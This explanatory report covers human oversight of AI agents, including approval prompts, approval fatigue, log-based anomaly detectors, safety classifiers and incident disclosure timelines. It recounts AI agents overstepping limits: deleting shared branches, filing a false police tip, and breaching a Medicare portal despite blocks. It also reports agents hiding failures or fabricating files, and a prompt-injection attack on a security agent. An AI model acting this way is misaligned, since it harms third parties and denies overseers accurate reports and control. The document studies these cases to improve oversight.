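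A California law on autonomous vehicles, signed on 30 September 2026, requires companies to report quarterly on immobilised vehicles and fleetwide failures, and to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Most of the law takes effect in July 2028. The communications capacity will not shorten a queue if there are too few agents to answer.

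An earlier version of the bill required one remote worker for every three vehicles, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment changing this to one for every five. The looser ratio would still mean 600 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles in service, compared with Waymo's 70. Legal 500's summary of the final law mentions no ratio. A fixed ratio would also ignore how often vehicles send requests for help, which changed eightfold in Seoul in two years.

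Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If each car needed 30 seconds of help once every 200 minutes, the larger fleet would keep 50 agents busy, and 70 would again look sufficient. But if a blackout caused 2,000 of those cars to each send one extra request within ten minutes, the request rate would triple. When cars need less help on ordinary days, a company can employ fewer agents per car, but it then has fewer people to respond when many cars stop at once.

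## Alerts and approval requests from AI software agents

A stopped robotaxi can block a street while it waits for an answer, but an AI software agent, which works through files, commands and websites, can usually wait for hours without causing harm. This gives the operator plenty of time to decide whether to approve the agent's next step. If the agent acts without asking, however, the operator may not find out for months.

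### Permissions and the task

An agent's expected envelope consists of its permissions and its task. Permissions determine what the agent can access, such as a folder or a database, and software can check them easily. The task is often only a sentence from the user. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. The agent's actions can then drift from what the user wanted.

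Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

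The same command would have been normal if the user had asked the agent to delete those branches. The context includes what the user said, who owns the branches and whether anyone can restore them. The destination can matter too, because code that is routinely sent to a team's private repository would be leaked if the agent sent it to a public one.

A person can learn of such a departure from a prompt shown before the agent acts, from software that reviews the agent's log, or from the agent's own report.

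### Permission prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user each file edit or command and waits for approval before carrying it out. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. To find out whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running the command.

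The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. If the researchers did not randomize when the swap happened, part of the drop could also reflect differences between testers with long sessions and those with short ones.

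The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own code, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result, but small flaws in the study's design would not easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study does not show how many safe commands the testers refused.

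Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tiredness is only part of the problem. Users have to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. To judge each request properly, they must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the possible side effects. Users who delegate more work also get less practice at it, so they may gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes.

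They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour plans that are easy to skim. Their paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so the loop remains a hypothesis.

Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The prompts may therefore give less protection in everyday use than the experiment suggests.

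### Reviewing the log

An agent's log records each tool it called, the input and the result. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from logs of normal runs. It works out the usual order of the tools and splits long runs into short units that recur. It then uses a language model to summarise the conditions for each unit, such as which symptoms lead to which hospital department. When it checks a new run, it looks first at the order of the tool calls and then at whether they meet these conditions.

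One test agent directs patients to medical departments. It normally extracts the symptoms, analyses them and then contacts a department for a checklist. If a patient reports foot pain and the agent contacts the ear, nose and throat department, each call and the order of the calls are normal, but the department is wrong for this patient. The second check is meant to catch this kind of contextual anomaly.

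The researchers compared the detector with ordinary language models that judged the same logs. The table shows the hit rate and the positive predictive value (PPV), which the researchers call recall and precision.

| Agent and language model | Plain model: PPV | Plain model: hit rate | TraceAegis: PPV | TraceAegis: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78% | 97% | 96% |
| Clinic, Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 76% | 72% | 93% |
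| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 98% | 35% | 77% | 71% |

TraceAegis helped most with familiar sequences that were wrong in their context. With DeepSeek-V3, it detected 148 of 150 such cases at the clinic, compared with 113 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. For the purchasing agent, however, some of the extra detections came with more false alarms.

The PPVs would be far lower in normal use. The published figures are consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in which the best version raised about ten false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. At that rate, if only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the PPV would fall from 97% to about 3%.

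Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested the detector on a technology company's agent that looks for security flaws. In one attack, hidden instructions in a file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The detector caught 132 of 140 anomalies planted in the order of the agent's steps. This figure counts only correct detections, not how often the detector would interrupt normal work.

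A reviewer also needs to know where a run went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 60,000 runs, half of which contained an error the researchers had inserted. They propose returning the agent to the step before the error so that it does not have to start again. On a balanced test set, the trained model had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%, compared with a recall of 69.0% for the same model without this training.

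TrajAD identified and described the exact faulty step in only 54% of cases, compared with under 6% for the untrained model. Without simulated physical tasks in its training data, the model detected anomalies in those tasks almost as well, but its success rate at finding the faulty step fell from 53% to 38%. An agent that goes back to the wrong step may keep the error or discard good work, so for now the step it identifies is more useful as a suggestion of where a person should look first.

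### The agent's own report

An agent usually ends a task by writing a summary of what it did. Suppose a user asks it to compare this year's sales with last year's, and last year's file is missing. A good summary would begin with the missing file. If the agent instead estimates last year's figures without saying so, the comparison looks complete, so the user gets no alert and has no reason to open the log.

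Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid a failure by giving unsupported results, replacing a source they could not reach or making up a file. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Case studies show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent admits a failure by giving it a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. Repeating such tests would show how often an agent does not report the failure, although failures in everyday tasks may be less obvious.

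Anthropic designed its classifier not to rely on the agent's account of its actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. When the designers added the explanations and tool results, the classifier performed worse on a test of dangerous actions. They think the agent's framing may have influenced the verdict, though the longer text may also have been harder to interpret.

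### How long it took to find out

Two incidents in 2026 show how long a departure can go unnoticed when nobody has to approve it.

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police request for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect.

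Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. They did not distinguish between filling in a form with invented text on a practice page, which is harmless, and doing so on a police site, which is wrong. The false tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

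In the other incident, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending in an internal test. When it could not get the data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. The agent found a way to run its own commands on the portal's server, read non-public files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

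Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The table uses Australian time for the breach.

| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer finds it | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| Developer tells the affected agency | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, 29 days later |
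| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

Detection took most of the time in both cases. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs, which it began after its agents had attacked other companies' systems in July. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, its models had broken into outside systems during security tests as early as April, but Anthropic didn't begin reviewing the transcripts until 23 July, at least 12 weeks later.

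Such reviews are hard because incidents are rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents. At that scale, even a detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would have produced about 4,800 false alarms.

In the Medicare case, the refusals the agent met were a simpler signal. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, quote the Australian prime minister as saying that blocks were telling the agent "no". A monitor that counted these refusals could have alerted someone at OpenAI or Services Australia that night. The government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

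OpenAI then emailed the notice to the wrong place, an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for a daily check. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

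Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties. Immediate notice would have shortened the 81-day delay in Philadelphia by 9 days and the 83-day delay in Australia by 29. Faster log review could have shortened the delays further, but only a check before the action could have prevented either incident. The typical delay cannot be inferred from these cases, because they are only the ones that developers found and disclosed.

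### Fewer prompts

Anthropic's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often would not be enough to remedy approval fatigue. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts might raise the share caught from 5% to 17% at best. The remaining prompts would also have to be easier to judge, or something else would have to check the actions.

Anthropic's "auto mode" shows users fewer approval prompts and uses a classifier to check some actions automatically. Actions that only read information run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier's fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second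 stage reasons about the action before deciding.

| Stage | Safe actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite a program's shared history.

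Blocking an action does not usually interrupt the user. The software gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. If false blocks occurred independently, it would take about 5,000 safe actions to reach 20, so most false alarms would never reach a person. But the user may also not learn that the agent attempted a dangerous action if the classifier blocked it.

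Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The experiment with testers is better evidence, because this comparison covers only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and says that the classifier may be worse than manual approval for someone who checks every action carefully.

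### Better questions

Another remedy is for agents to ask for approval only for actions with serious consequences. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests that banks consider an action's effect on customers, the money at risk, the uncertainty and whether they can reverse it. By that standard, an agent could collect documents without approval but would need it for a large transfer to a new recipient.

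Usage data from Claude Code offer some indirect evidence that people pay more attention when they can see how an agent's steps fit together. Users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. But plans may also contain more to disagree with, and users may reject them because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. A direct test would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single prompt, and compare how often people caught it.

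Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar approach for finished work, in which the agent completes a logical unit and then shows all its changes together so that the user can judge related actions at once. This suits edits that the user can undo, but it comes too late for a sent email or a deleted database. They also propose checking the agent's summary against the raw log, which could reveal a missing file that the summary didn't mention. They report no experiment of their own on whether either method helps people catch more errors.

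Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to measure whether reviewers still notice them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester, which shows that the measurement is practical. It did not test whether missing a planted error, or taking a break afterwards, makes people more careful. Employers could also use the results to judge staff, a risk Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

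### Automatic stops

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses during its internal tests to look for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can take hours to investigate because the agent has already stopped. Stopping an agent can cause harm, since one that is halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, but software can often restore an earlier copy.

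The evidence for these stops comes from tests on agents' actions, which didn't measure how people respond to the alerts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic's tools blocked every case from its October report when the company tested them. The engineers already knew about these cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the tools would handle unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that the safeguards and monitoring are reliable.
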